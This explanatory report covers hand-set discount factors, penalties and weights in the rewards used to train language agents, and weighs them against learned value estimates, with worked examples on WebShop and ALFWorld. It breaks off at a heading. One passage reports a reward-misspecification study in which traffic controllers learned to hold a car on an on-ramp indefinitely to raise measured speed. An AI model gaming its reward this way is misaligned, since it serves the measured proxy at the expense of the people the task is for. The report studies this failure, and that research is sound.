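# Hand-set discounts and weights in the rewards of language agents, and learned estimates in their place

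## How language agents are rewarded, and where hand-set numbers enter

A language agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns by acting in an environment and reading the results. It might search the web, edit a codebase or move around a simulated house. Developers often improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

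Reward functions often contain numbers that nobody derived from the task. A designer might reduce the final reward by five per cent for every extra turn, or subtract a tenth of a point for a malformed command. A *hand-set coefficient* is any discount, weight, bonus or penalty that a designer chose and that training does not change. It can work well in the environment where the designer tuned it but reward the wrong behaviour in another. One remedy is to replace it with a learned estimate, which comes from a model trained to estimate how much each turn was worth, though learned estimates can also be wrong when the environment changes.

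### A purchase in six turns

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 written instructions. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that can stand rain and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can search, open a product, choose a size or colour, go back, and buy. Buying ends the attempt, and the agent receives a reward only at that point. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how much of the instruction the purchase satisfies, and only a full 1 counts as success. The example here uses a simpler reward of 1 for a product that fits the instruction and 0 for anything else.

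Suppose the agent searches, opens the second product on the results page, sees it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product, picks a size and buys. Each model output, together with the store's response, is a *turn*, and the six turns make up a *trajectory*. The 1 at the end is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the whole trajectory, whereas a *step reward* would score one turn, such as opening the right product.

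The *return* of a turn is the reward that arrives from that turn onwards. Designers can shrink distant rewards with a *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn between it and the action that receives the credit. Write r(k) for the reward at turn k and T for the last turn. The discounted return of turn t is then

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

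With an outcome reward alone, every term but the last is zero, so R(t) is just the final score times γ^(T−t).

| Turn | Action | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Open the wrong product | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Go back | 1 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Open the right product | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Pick a size | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | Buy | 1 | 1.00 |

Without a discount, the wrong click and the right click get the same score. With one, the right click scores higher, and Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) use almost exactly this case in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* to show how their method tells good clicks from bad. But the wrong click scores lower only because it came two turns earlier. The search, which was sensible, scores lower still because it came before both clicks. Their method compares only actions taken from the same page, so the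 search is never compared with the clicks, but the ranking of the two clicks still depends only on elapsed turns.

If the agent had gone straight to the right product, it would have finished in four turns, and the search would have received a credit of 0.86 instead of 0.77. The difference is the *length tax*, the credit that earlier turns lose when a discounted trajectory gets longer.

In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all language-model training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discounting, and that any lower value creates a preference for shorter outputs. Some methods for multi-turn agents, including Feng and colleagues', set γ below 1.

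### Why one final score teaches little

*Credit assignment* means deciding how much each turn contributed to the final result. A popular way of training on outcome rewards hardly attempts it. In *group comparison*, whose best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the trainer samples several trajectories for one task and scores each against the group's average. The score is an *advantage*, a measure of how much better an action or trajectory did than some reference level:

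advantage = (return of the trajectory − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at buying the sneakers and four succeed. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Every turn gets the advantage of its whole trajectory, so the wrong click in the six-turn purchase gets +1 and an excellent search in a failed attempt gets −1. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

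This problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent trajectories and cites a software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64. One bad tool call at turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and dozens of correct turns are then blamed along with it.

A discount does not help with failed trajectories, because their reward is zero and stays zero when discounted. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) show formally in *PGPO* that, without side penalties, all actions from failed trajectories get the same credit, even when the trainer compares only actions taken from the same state. In their household example, the agent must heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, it opens the right cabinet but later wanders off. In another, it wastes a turn walking to the cabinet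 where it already stands. With outcome-based credit, both moves can get about the same low rating.

Learned estimates address this problem directly. A *value function*, or critic, predicts the reward still to come from a given point in a trajectory. The advantage of an action is then the expected return after the action minus the expected return before it. If the critic predicts 0.6 at the results page and 0.8 after the agent opens the first product, that click has an advantage of +0.2, even if the agent later picks the wrong size and fails. A *process reward model* is trained to score individual turns, usually from human labels or sampled continuations. Both methods require training an additional model. Group comparison became popular largely because it needs no critic, which saves memory and avoids training a second model.

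### The numbers designers add

In their standard introduction to reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto say that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote this advice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and observe that practitioners seldom follow it, because success-or-failure signals can be so hard to learn from. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in all eight driving projects whose authors described their process. The designers wrote a weighted sum, trained the agent, adjusted the weights or the terms, and trained it again.

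Automating reward design has not changed the pattern much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots and revises it after each round of training. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients. People seem to add terms to rewards out of habit as well as need. When Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small task that every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, 97% still added terms.

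The hand-set numbers in language agents' rewards come in three kinds:

- **Discounts over time**, such as γ = 0.95.
- **Fixed bonuses or penalties for events**, such as a bonus for a valid tool call or a deduction for a malformed one.
- **Weights between reward terms**, which set how much one aim counts against another. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, describe an agent called AGILE whose reward balances finishing the task against the cost of asking a human expert.

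Feng and colleagues' recipe contains all three. It discounts at 0.95, deducts 0.1 for each invalid action, and gives the page-level comparison a weight of 1 relative to the whole-trajectory one, "without further tuning". That weight applies to advantages rather than rewards, but it serves the same purpose. The reward for success is 10. The reward numbers are the same in the online store and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and Zheng and colleagues reuse the 10 and the −0.1 in both. *STAPO* (2026), a related training method, keeps the deduction of 0.1 in the same two environments but sets the reward for success at 1.

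So a success offsets a hundred invalid actions in one recipe and ten in the other. If the deductions add up over a trajectory, an agent that puts the mug away after eleven invalid commands ends with −0.1 under the *STAPO* numbers, below an agent that fails without any invalid commands. This cannot happen when success earns 10, because the household tasks stop after 50 turns. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not remove the discrepancy, because it cancels the overall scale of the rewards but leaves the ratio of the success reward to the penalty unchanged.

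The discount transfers no better from one task to another. *STAPO* caps household tasks at 50 turns and shopping tasks at 15. At γ = 0.95, the first move of a successful attempt that runs to the cap receives about 8% of the final reward in a household task and about 49% in a shopping task.

None of this proves that the shared numbers do harm, and the reported results of all three methods were good with them. But nothing in the tasks involving mugs or sneakers determines whether the right exchange rate is ten or a hundred.

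### Over-specified, wrong and open rewards

An *over-specified reward* fixes numbers that the goal does not determine, so they are right only in some environments. The goal "Buy sneakers that fit this description" does not determine how much the reward should shrink with each turn. A discount discourages idle browsing in a store where the first search result is usually correct. But in a store with misleading titles, where the agent has to open several products and read the details, the same discount reduces the credit for the searching and checking that the purchase depends on.

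The literature has no settled name for over-specification. The nearest established idea is Booth and colleagues' *overfit* reward function. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r1 is overfit to a narrow set of contexts if another reward r2 does worse than r1 in that set but better across a wider one, judged by the true measure of the task. Their definition covers any kind of context and reward, while over-specification specifically concerns environments and numbers.

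Their experiment with the 30 experts shows how a hand-set number can depend on an unstated assumption about the environment. An agent on a small grid has to keep itself fed, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward in effect assumed that the food was close. It gave the agent half a point for every step it was hungry but not thirsty, which was harmless over a short distance. When the food was far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

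A good value for one coefficient also depends on the others. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 variants of the grid reward and ranked the variants by how well the agents did. The ranking at a discount of γ = 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with the ranking at γ = 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). The experiment used one toy domain and no language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that anyone can pick a good bonus without knowing the discount.

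A reward that measures the wrong quantity is a different fault, which no choice of coefficient can fix. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained traffic controllers to maximise average speed when the real aim was short commutes. The larger models learned to hold a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, which kept highway traffic moving but meant the people in that car never arrived.

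What Pan and colleagues call *misweighting* is closer to the subject of this report. A misweighted reward has the right components in the wrong proportions. Only one of their four misweighted rewards lowered true performance in the main comparison, while three of the four rewards that measured a wrong quantity did, so a somewhat wrong weight can evidently be harmless. With a misweighted Atari reward, however, longer training did eventually hurt performance. A misweighted reward is wrong in the environment at hand, whereas an over-specified one may be exactly right there and fail somewhere else.

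Other rewards do not fully specify the goal. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) calls success-or-failure rewards *underspecified* because they do not separate purposeful from accidental success. In Yao and colleagues' tests in the store, a fixed rule that pastes the instruction into the search box and buys the first result succeeds 9.6% of the time, and each of those purchases earns the same reward of 1 as a careful one. Roboticists use the word similarly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), it refers to features of a task that a person's teaching leaves undetermined. Designers often set coefficients by hand to fill such gaps, and the reward becomes over-specified when those coefficients suit only one environment.

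### Three ways an environment can change

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted, and should be interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Their example is a robot whose designer tested it on grass and dirt. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour until the robot encounters lava, so these tests cannot show which one the designer meant.

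For a language agent, "a new environment" can mean several things, and evidence about one says little about the others.

**Coefficient transfer.** A developer tunes a coefficient in one environment and then uses it to train an agent in another, such as using a discount chosen for household chores to train a shopping agent. The agent learns afresh, and only the coefficient carries over. The experts' grid rewards failed in this way. Most experiments on language agents also belong in this category, since researchers usually retune or retrain in a second environment. Very few compare a hand-set reward with a learned one under the same change.

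The tasks change during training. A developer may start the shopping agent on one-line requests and later give it instructions with six conditions, so that a good purchase takes twelve turns instead of four. The same discount that suited the early tasks then reduces the credit for the opening search much more.

**Change in use.** A trained agent or reward model faces a new environment when the store redesigns its pages or the agent moves to another store. Researchers simulate this with a *held-out environment*, one that they did not use to train the agent or the reward model. The coefficients no longer act after training, so any harm they do comes through habits the agent has already learned, such as buying too early. However, developers can keep a process reward model running to choose among the agent's candidate actions, and its mistakes on the redesigned pages then affect the purchase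 directly.

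## Discounting the final reward: the schemes in use and what they assume

A research agent may make dozens of searches and then produce one answer, which a grader marks right or wrong. The simplest discounting scheme gives earlier turns a smaller share of the reward for a right answer. In a successful run of T turns, turn t receives γ^(T−t) times the outcome reward, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

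### Two research agents trained this way

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is an agent that searches the web, reads pages and runs code. The company trained it on outcome rewards and applied the discount to correct trajectories "to promote efficiency", since early actions then earn more in a shorter success than in a longer one.

The announcement gives no value for γ, and the value matters a good deal at this agent's usual trajectory lengths. The agent takes 23 reasoning steps on average, and a trajectory can run past 50. At γ = 0.95, the first step would earn 32% of the reward in a 23-step success and 8% in a 50-step success. At γ = 0.995, it would earn 90% and 78%. Extra steps were also sometimes useful. In an early test, Moonshot AI found that a version with better memory management took 30% more iterations, gathered more information and performed better.

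Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, use the same formula with γ = 0.995. Their agent keeps a running report and discards most of its earlier history after each turn, so it can continue for thousands of turns without filling its context window. They discount the reward because every call to an outside service costs money and unnecessary exploration makes the user wait. They also argue that an agent that succeeds in 5 well-chosen steps should rank above one that succeeds after meandering for 20.

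The third step receives 0.995² ≈ 0.99 of the final reward in a 5-step success and 0.995¹⁷ ≈ 0.918 in a 20-step success. Training also caps attempts at 32 turns, so the first turn of a success never receives less than about 86% of the reward. The discount looks mild, and it shortened the average trajectory by 5.7% compared with undiscounted training, at similar accuracy.

In some groups, though, normalization makes the preference for short successes much stronger. Chen and colleagues compare each turn's reward with those of all turns from all attempts at the same question, then divide the difference by the standard deviation. In a group that contains only the 5-step and the 20-step success, the third step gets an advantage of about +1.0 in the short trajectory and −1.5 in the long one. Moving γ closer to 1 barely changes this, because the differences between the rewards shrink along with their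 standard deviation. If the group also contains failures, the gap between rewards of 0 and 1 accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the preference becomes small again. γ therefore controls the strength of the preference in mixed groups, but when every attempt succeeds, almost any value below 1 produces about the same preference.

Discounts are also used for reasons other than efficiency. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each tool-using turn its own reward and adds a discount because those rewards would otherwise not depend on the order of the turns. It justifies the discount by traditional practice in reinforcement learning and does not claim that shorter attempts are better.

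### Why most training leaves γ at 1

These schemes are exceptions. Yang and colleagues found γ = 1 in nearly all language-model training frameworks. They point out that the original reason for discounting, to keep rewards from adding up to infinity in a task that never ends, doesn't apply there. A language model's output always ends, so the sum is finite without a discount.

Comparing whole trajectories within a group gives every turn in a trajectory the same advantage, so it behaves like γ = 1 even when nobody has chosen a discount. *Turn-PPO* (2025) notes that treating a whole turn as the unit of action does not change this. Using a critic does, because it can estimate a separate discounted return from each turn onward.

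*GEM* (2025), which introduces a collection of training environments for language agents, describes the efficiency incentive from γ < 1 as incompatible with GRPO. That is true of credit for individual turns, but a trainer can still discount the score of each whole attempt before comparing attempts within the group. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics answers, multiplying the correctness reward by γ once for every token of reasoning. Shorter correct answers then get a higher advantage than longer ones in the same group, though all tokens in an answer still share one advantage.

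According to *GEM*, researchers who use GRPO without a discount have instead tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient agents. This replaces one hand-set number with another. With a 15-turn cap and no discount, a purchase in 4 turns earns the same reward as one in 14, and a purchase in 16 turns is impossible.

### A horizon, or a chance of being cut off

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of turns ahead that still matter to the agent. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 turns. The weights fall gradually, so a reward 20 turns ahead still counts for 36% of its value, while one 60 turns ahead counts for less than 5%.

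The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that a session survives each turn. Suppose a browser session has a 5% chance of crashing on every turn, and a crash loses everything. A plan that takes T turns and would otherwise succeed with probability p now succeeds with probability p × 0.95^T, which is also its discounted value at γ = 0.95, counting one factor of γ per turn. Training with the discount in a reliable environment therefore has the same goal as training without one in an environment that crashes at random. The average session in the crashing environment lasts 1/(1−γ) turns, so the two interpretations give the same horizon.

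| γ | Chance of ending at each turn | Effective horizon | First turn's credit, 10-turn success | 50-turn success | 200-turn success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 20 turns | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.97 | 3% | 33 turns | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 turns | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 200 turns | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Few environments for language agents end like this. The simulated store ends an attempt when the agent buys something or reaches the turn limit. The chance of an outside interruption is zero on every turn before the limit and 100% at the limit, so no constant rate can represent it. A developer who picks a discount of 0.95 for the store is training the agent as if every turn had a 5% chance of interruption.

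Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection for agents that play video games. They write the chance of being cut off as a *hazard rate* λ, where γ = e^(−λ), so choosing a single γ assumes that λ is known exactly. Their games generate new levels automatically, and episode length varied widely between levels even for a well-trained agent. A single γ therefore discounts the same final reward slightly at the start of a short level and heavily at the start of a long one, and the agent cannot know in advance how long a level will be.

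If the hazard rate is uncertain, the sensible weight is an average over the possible rates. For an exponential distribution of rates with mean k, the average comes out as

weight after t turns = 1 / (1 + k·t)

*Hyperbolic discounting* divides a reward t turns away by 1 + kt, so the reward's value falls much more slowly in the long run than under a fixed rate λ. With k = 0.05, a reward 100 turns away keeps 17% of its value, compared with 0.7% when λ = 0.05. Nafi and colleagues approximated the hyperbolic curve by estimating values at five discount factors at once. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game, tested them on the full range of levels, and reported good results on more than half of the games. The agents were not language models, and k is still set by hand, but an error in k changes a distant reward's value by a smaller proportion than the same error in λ.

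### The length tax

The horizon describes how much a distant reward counts. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) answers a related question with a short proof of how much one additional turn reduces the discounted reward of the turns before it. The proof allows for step rewards r as well as the outcome reward R, because the paper's method scores each turn by how many of a task's acceptance checks it newly satisfies.

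Pick a turn k and an earlier turn t (or k itself). Collect everything that turn t is credited with from rewards after turn k:

D(t) = γ^(k+1−t)·r(k+1) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T) + γ^(T−t)·R

Now insert one turn after turn k that leaves the environment unchanged. Every reward in D(t) arrives one turn later and picks up another factor of γ, so D(t) becomes γ·D(t). The rewards up to turn k stay where they were. The credit of turn t therefore falls by

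(1 − γ) × D(t)

When the only reward is the final one, D(t) is all the credit turn t receives. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces that credit by 5%, which compounds to about 40% over ten turns. At γ = 1, extra turns do not reduce it.

In the six-turn sneaker purchase, suppose the agent opens the right product and then reads the details page before it picks a size. The rewards for the first four turns fall from 0.77, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.74, 0.77, 0.81 and 0.86. Picking the size and buying still earn 0.95 and 1.00. The new turn earns 0.90, more than the click that opened the right product. The extra turn lowers the rewards only for the turns before it, whether it was useful or pointless.

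Chen and colleagues want their discount to discourage repeated searches, circular reasoning and unfocused browsing. It penalises all of these, but it penalises a necessary check at the same rate, because the loss depends only on the number of turns. Reading a details page "leaves the environment unchanged" by the proof's definition, even though the agent learns from it.

A check can still increase the expected discounted reward by making success more likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p without the check, a one-turn check must raise that probability above p/γ. At γ = 0.95 and p = 80%, the agent should skip any one-turn check that does not bring success above 84.2%, a threshold that the instruction to buy rain-proof sneakers does not contain.

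Discounting still penalizes slower successes when step rewards are added. Ma and colleagues compare two illustrative successes that pass the same three checks. One takes 8 turns and passes the checks at turns 2, 5 and 8, and the other takes 16 turns and passes them at turns 4, 10 and 16. With a total of 0.5 for the checks and 1 for success, the first turn's return is 1.5 for both at γ = 1. At γ = 0.95, it is 1.11 for the faster one and 0.79 for the slower one.

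They also identify a conflict in methods that add a turn-level comparison to a whole-trajectory one. Their trajectory comparison uses undiscounted scores, so if the turn-level comparison uses discounted returns, the two parts of the training signal have different objectives unless γ = 1. Training can then reinforce a long, successful attempt as a whole while giving its early turns less credit because the attempt was long.

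### Two routes through one website

The tax becomes a problem when it changes which behaviour scores best. Suppose an agent has to file an insurance claim on a website and can choose between two routes at the start. The hasty route takes 10 turns and succeeds 60% of the time. The careful route checks the policy number and the dates, takes 20 turns and succeeds 90% of the time. The value of a route is its success rate times γ^T. (The first turn's own credit has one factor of γ fewer, which affects both routes equally.)

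At γ = 0.97 the careful route is worth more, so a developer who tested the reward on these routes would be satisfied with it. The site then adds confirmation pages, which double the length of both routes.

| Route | Success rate | Turns before | Value before | Turns after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 60% | 10 | 0.442 | 20 | 0.326 |
| Careful | 90% | 20 | 0.489 | 40 | 0.266 |

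The hasty route now earns the higher average reward, although the user wants the same thing and each route works as often as before. If the developer retrains the agent on the new site with the old discount, the agent will be rewarded more for a route that fails four times in ten.

The reversal comes from the *difference* in length between the routes. The careful route wins when

γ^(T_careful − T_hasty) > p_hasty / p_careful

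On the old site the careful route takes 10 more turns, and it wins because 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 exceeds 60/90 = 0.67. On the new site it takes 20 more turns and loses, because 0.97²⁰ = 0.54 is below 0.67. The break-even γ has risen from about 0.960 to about 0.980. If the site had instead added a ten-turn login to both routes, the difference would have stayed at 10 turns and the careful route would still have won. A reversal therefore requires a change that adds more turns to the better route than to the worse one, which happens whenever every step takes proportionally longer.

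Even if the careful route always succeeded on the new site, it would be worth only 0.97⁴⁰ = 0.296, less than the hasty route's 0.326.

This example is a calculation with invented success rates, and it assumes that training settles on the route with the higher discounted value. Real agents may never discover one of the routes, or may mix them. The example still shows that a reward can be right for one version of a site and wrong for the next, even when the user wants the same thing.

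### How close to 1 is close enough

On either version of the site, a γ of 0.99 would have favoured the careful route. This is an instance of a general result about *Blackwell optimality*. A policy (a way of choosing actions) is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1.

Ayoub and colleagues prove what such a policy looks like when the reward is a single 0 or 1 at the end and attempts have a maximum length. Let p be a policy's success rate and L the average length of its successes. For γ near 1, its discounted value is approximately

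p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

and the error shrinks with the square of 1−γ. As γ approaches 1, the second factor approaches 1 and only p matters. Among policies with the same p, the one with the smaller L comes out ahead. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible success rate and, among policies that share it, the shortest successes. Discounting can save turns without sacrificing any successes, provided that γ lies above a threshold. They call the threshold the *Blackwell discount factor* and prove that it is below 1 for any finite set of policies.

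In the two-route example, the threshold is the break-even value, which was 0.960 before the site changed and 0.980 afterwards. The developer's discount of 0.97 fell between the two.

The threshold also rises when the two policies have similar success rates. If the careful route succeeded 90% of the time and the hasty one 88%, with the original lengths, γ would have to exceed 0.997 for the careful route to have the higher discounted return. Someone in a hurry might gladly give up two percentage points to save ten turns. The theorem assumes that any gain in success, however small, is worth any number of extra turns, and the goal of a real task may not settle whether that is true either.

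Ayoub and colleagues derive a value of γ that is always safe and can be calculated in advance, but it is a worst-case bound and useless as a setting. For a deterministic problem with ten states (counting the same page at different turns as different states), the formula puts the safe region within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. In practice, they advise searching for the threshold by bisection. The developer first trains without a discount, then adjusts γ until accuracy starts to fall below that baseline. This is sound advice, but it finds the threshold for only one environment and one model, and the developer has to repeat the search when either changes.

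For a finite collection of environments, any γ above the highest of their thresholds is safe in all of them. The guarantee doesn't extend to other environments, because a site with longer forms, for example, can have a threshold above the chosen γ.

In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) bound how much total reward an agent can lose by maximising the discounted return instead. One term in the bound is proportional to the maximum trajectory length times (1−γ), and better training on the discounted objective does not reduce it. To keep that term constant when trajectories double in length, a developer has to halve 1−γ. The break-even value of 1−γ also halved in the two-route example, from 0.040 to 0.020. The bound is an upper limit for agents that choose actions from estimated values, so it does not predict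 a language agent's actual loss.

Setting γ extremely close to 1 everywhere would avoid the problem, but Yin and colleagues cite earlier findings that high discount factors make training slower and less stable. They also construct an environment with a loop in which no γ below 1 leads to the right behaviour. This is consistent with the theorem of Ayoub and colleagues, because the loop can go on forever and one of its rewards is set equal to γ, so raising γ raises that reward too. This failure cannot occur for an agent with a turn limit and a single fixed reward at the end.

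### Counting in tokens or in turns

A discount also depends on what counts as one step. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and much training software treats each token as an action. If γ applies per token, a long tool call loses credit even though it is a single turn.

In 2024, Wen, Wan and colleagues, in *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, worked out how far discounting per token departs from discounting per action. They separated the discount between tokens of the same action from the discount between actions. When the first is below 1, the value of an early token is lower than the value of the action it belongs to, and the gap grows with the number of tokens that follow. In effect, later words count for more than earlier ones in training. In most sentences and programs, a word's position is a poor guide to its importance,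 although in "walk to the kitchen" the last word does happen to name the agent's choice.

The size of the error depends heavily on the task. Actions in their simulated kitchen and household had 5 to 10 tokens. At a discount of 0.95 per token, the first token of a 10-token action keeps 63% of the credit. In their data-science tasks, an action could run to 128 tokens, and the first token would keep 0.15%. To fix this, they use γ = 1 within an action and a lower value between actions. The problem matters more now because agents write much longer turns. Ma and colleagues allow up to 2,048 tokens in one. *Turn-PPO* avoids the problem by treating each turn as a single action and discounting per turn.

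Per-token discounting makes sense when the developer's goal is to use fewer tokens. Ayoub and colleagues use it to shorten reasoning, applying it only to the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The discounts they tested on those problems were tiny. In one series, 1−γ was between one and five ten-millionths, so a 500-token answer lost at most 0.025% of its reward, yet answers still became shorter. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains this. When every answer in a group is correct, the division turns even tiny differences in reward into sizeable advantages, as in the 5-step and 20-step comparison. So a developer who judges a discount by how much reward it removes can badly underestimate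 its effect.

The effect of discounting by turn also depends on the environment, because the tools determine how much an agent can do in one turn. The search tool in *IterResearch* accepts several queries in one call, so three searches can discount the final reward by a single factor of γ. In a store whose search box takes one query at a time, the same three searches discount it by γ³. With the same γ, an agent may learn to search thoroughly with the first tool and hastily with the second.

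### When a discount is worth having

Without a discount, the reward doesn't favour a faster strategy over a slower one that succeeds just as reliably. *GEM* includes a game in which the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Given enough turns, trying 1, 2, 3 and so on always succeeds, and so does halving the range each time, which takes about six guesses at most. Both strategies earn the same undiscounted reward, but a discount favours halving, and agents trained with lower γ moved towards it. The preference for speed is harmless in this game because no strategy gains accuracy by taking longer.

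A discount can also reduce *variance*, the random scatter in the training signal. If every turn has a step reward with some independent noise, the undiscounted return from the start of a 50-turn trajectory contains the noise of all 50 turns. At γ = 0.95 the variance is about a fifth as large, because the later turns hardly count. The signal is steadier but carries less information about distant consequences. This benefit is weaker when the only reward comes at the end, because the discount then shrinks the useful signal along with the noise. The discount still shifts emphasis towards the last turns, whose connection with the result is usually easier to learn. This may be part of why Wen and colleagues got better results in a household task with a discount of 0.95 between actions than with 1.

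The case for a discount is strongest when each turn has a real cost. If a completed claim is worth 10 dollars to the user and each turn costs 5 cents in fees and waiting time, a turn costs 0.5% of a success, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.995. The task then determines γ, and the reward is not over-specified. The same holds if sessions time out at a steady rate that the developer has measured.

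A price per step is only approximately equivalent to a discount. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small cost per step as equivalent to discounting, and near γ = 1 both schemes reward success first and brevity second. But a flat cost also applies to failed attempts, so an agent that expects to fail can save money by giving up early. Under a discount, a failure earns zero whether it took 3 turns or 300. The calculated γ also depends on the prices used. If the cost of each turn changes to 50 cents, the same calculation gives a γ of about 0.95, and an agent trained at 0.995 will keep making searches that cost more than they are worth.

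## What happened when the discount was varied

In theory, a discount shortens an agent's attempts and lowers accuracy when the better strategy takes longer. Several research groups have tested this by training the same agent with different values of γ. The results range from a clear benefit to a loss of 17 percentage points, and task length explains only part of the difference.

### Tasks that take a few turns

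The number-guessing game in *GEM* suits a discount because its fastest strategy is also perfectly reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight language model, on the game with a version of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that reinforces each action in proportion to the reward that follows it. They normalised the returns across all turns in a training batch. Agents trained with a smaller discount factor γ used fewer guesses and approached the count that only binary search can reach. *GEM* puts that count at log₂(50), or about 5.6. The true optimum is slightly lower, at 4.9 guesses on average, because a guess can hit the number before the search has narrowed the range to one.

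A discount also helped in a more practical setting. In *PORTool*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a virtual assistant that answers questions about weather, flights, sports and similar subjects by calling tools from a set of 21. They used 3,072 real user queries and allowed at most six steps per query. Their method samples eight attempts at each query as a tree, so several attempts share their first steps and then branch. The score of a step combines a formatting reward of at most 0.25, given for valid tool calls that run successfully, with the final results of the attempts that pass through that step, discounted by γ for every remaining step.

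Wu and colleagues compared four values of γ. At 0.95, the assistant earned the highest outcome and formatting rewards and took the fewest steps. At γ = 0, the final result counts only toward the last step's score, so formatting alone determines the score of every earlier step. With this setting, the assistant learned more slowly and ended with a lower outcome reward. At γ = 1, which applies no discount, the assistant eventually earned a competitive outcome reward but took more steps.

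The six-step cap limits how much harm a discount of 0.95 can do. The first step of a six-step success keeps 77% of the final reward, and at the trained assistants' average of about three steps, it keeps 90%. In a 30-step success, the first step would keep only 23%, which is less than the formatting reward's ceiling of 0.25. Wu and colleagues require correctness to outweigh formatting at every step, and whether that ceiling achieves this depends on both γ and the length of the task.

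Their outcome reward is −1 for a wrong answer, so discounting makes the first step's penalty smaller the longer a failed attempt runs. At γ = 0.95, the first step gets −0.95 in a two-step failure and −0.77 in a six-step failure. The discount thus favours fast successes and slow failures. The undiscounted comparison of whole attempts treats both failures alike.

A discount can lower performance even on short tasks. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on quests that took four commands to solve, in games generated by TextWorld, a text adventure generator. Two of the configurations they tried in a search for good training settings differed only in the discount γ. The agent trained at γ = 1 won 78 of 100 test games, and the one trained at γ = 0.99 won 66.

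With 100 games, a 12-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so chance may account for some of it. The win rate was also not unusually sensitive to γ compared with the other settings tested. Halving the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point also lowered the win rate by 12 points.

Still, the loss is surprising for such a mild discount. If γ = 0.99 applied once per command, the first of four commands would keep 97% of the reward. But Wang and Ammanabrolu define rewards at the token level and attach each one to the last token of a command. If the discount also applies per token, the first token of a 40-token solution keeps only 68% of the reward.

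They also varied the limit on turns, which some developers tune instead of a discount. In the four-command quests, raising the limit from 6 steps to 8 increased success from 55% to 73%. They describe the benefit of raising it further as negligible, although success rose another 15 points with a limit of 16. In repairs to real software, raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 increased success from 3% to 22%, though they also doubled the agent's token allowance. A limit that is ample for the quests would thus be too low for the repairs, so a turn limit needs retuning for each task as much as a discount does.

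### A discount of 0.95 in AppWorld

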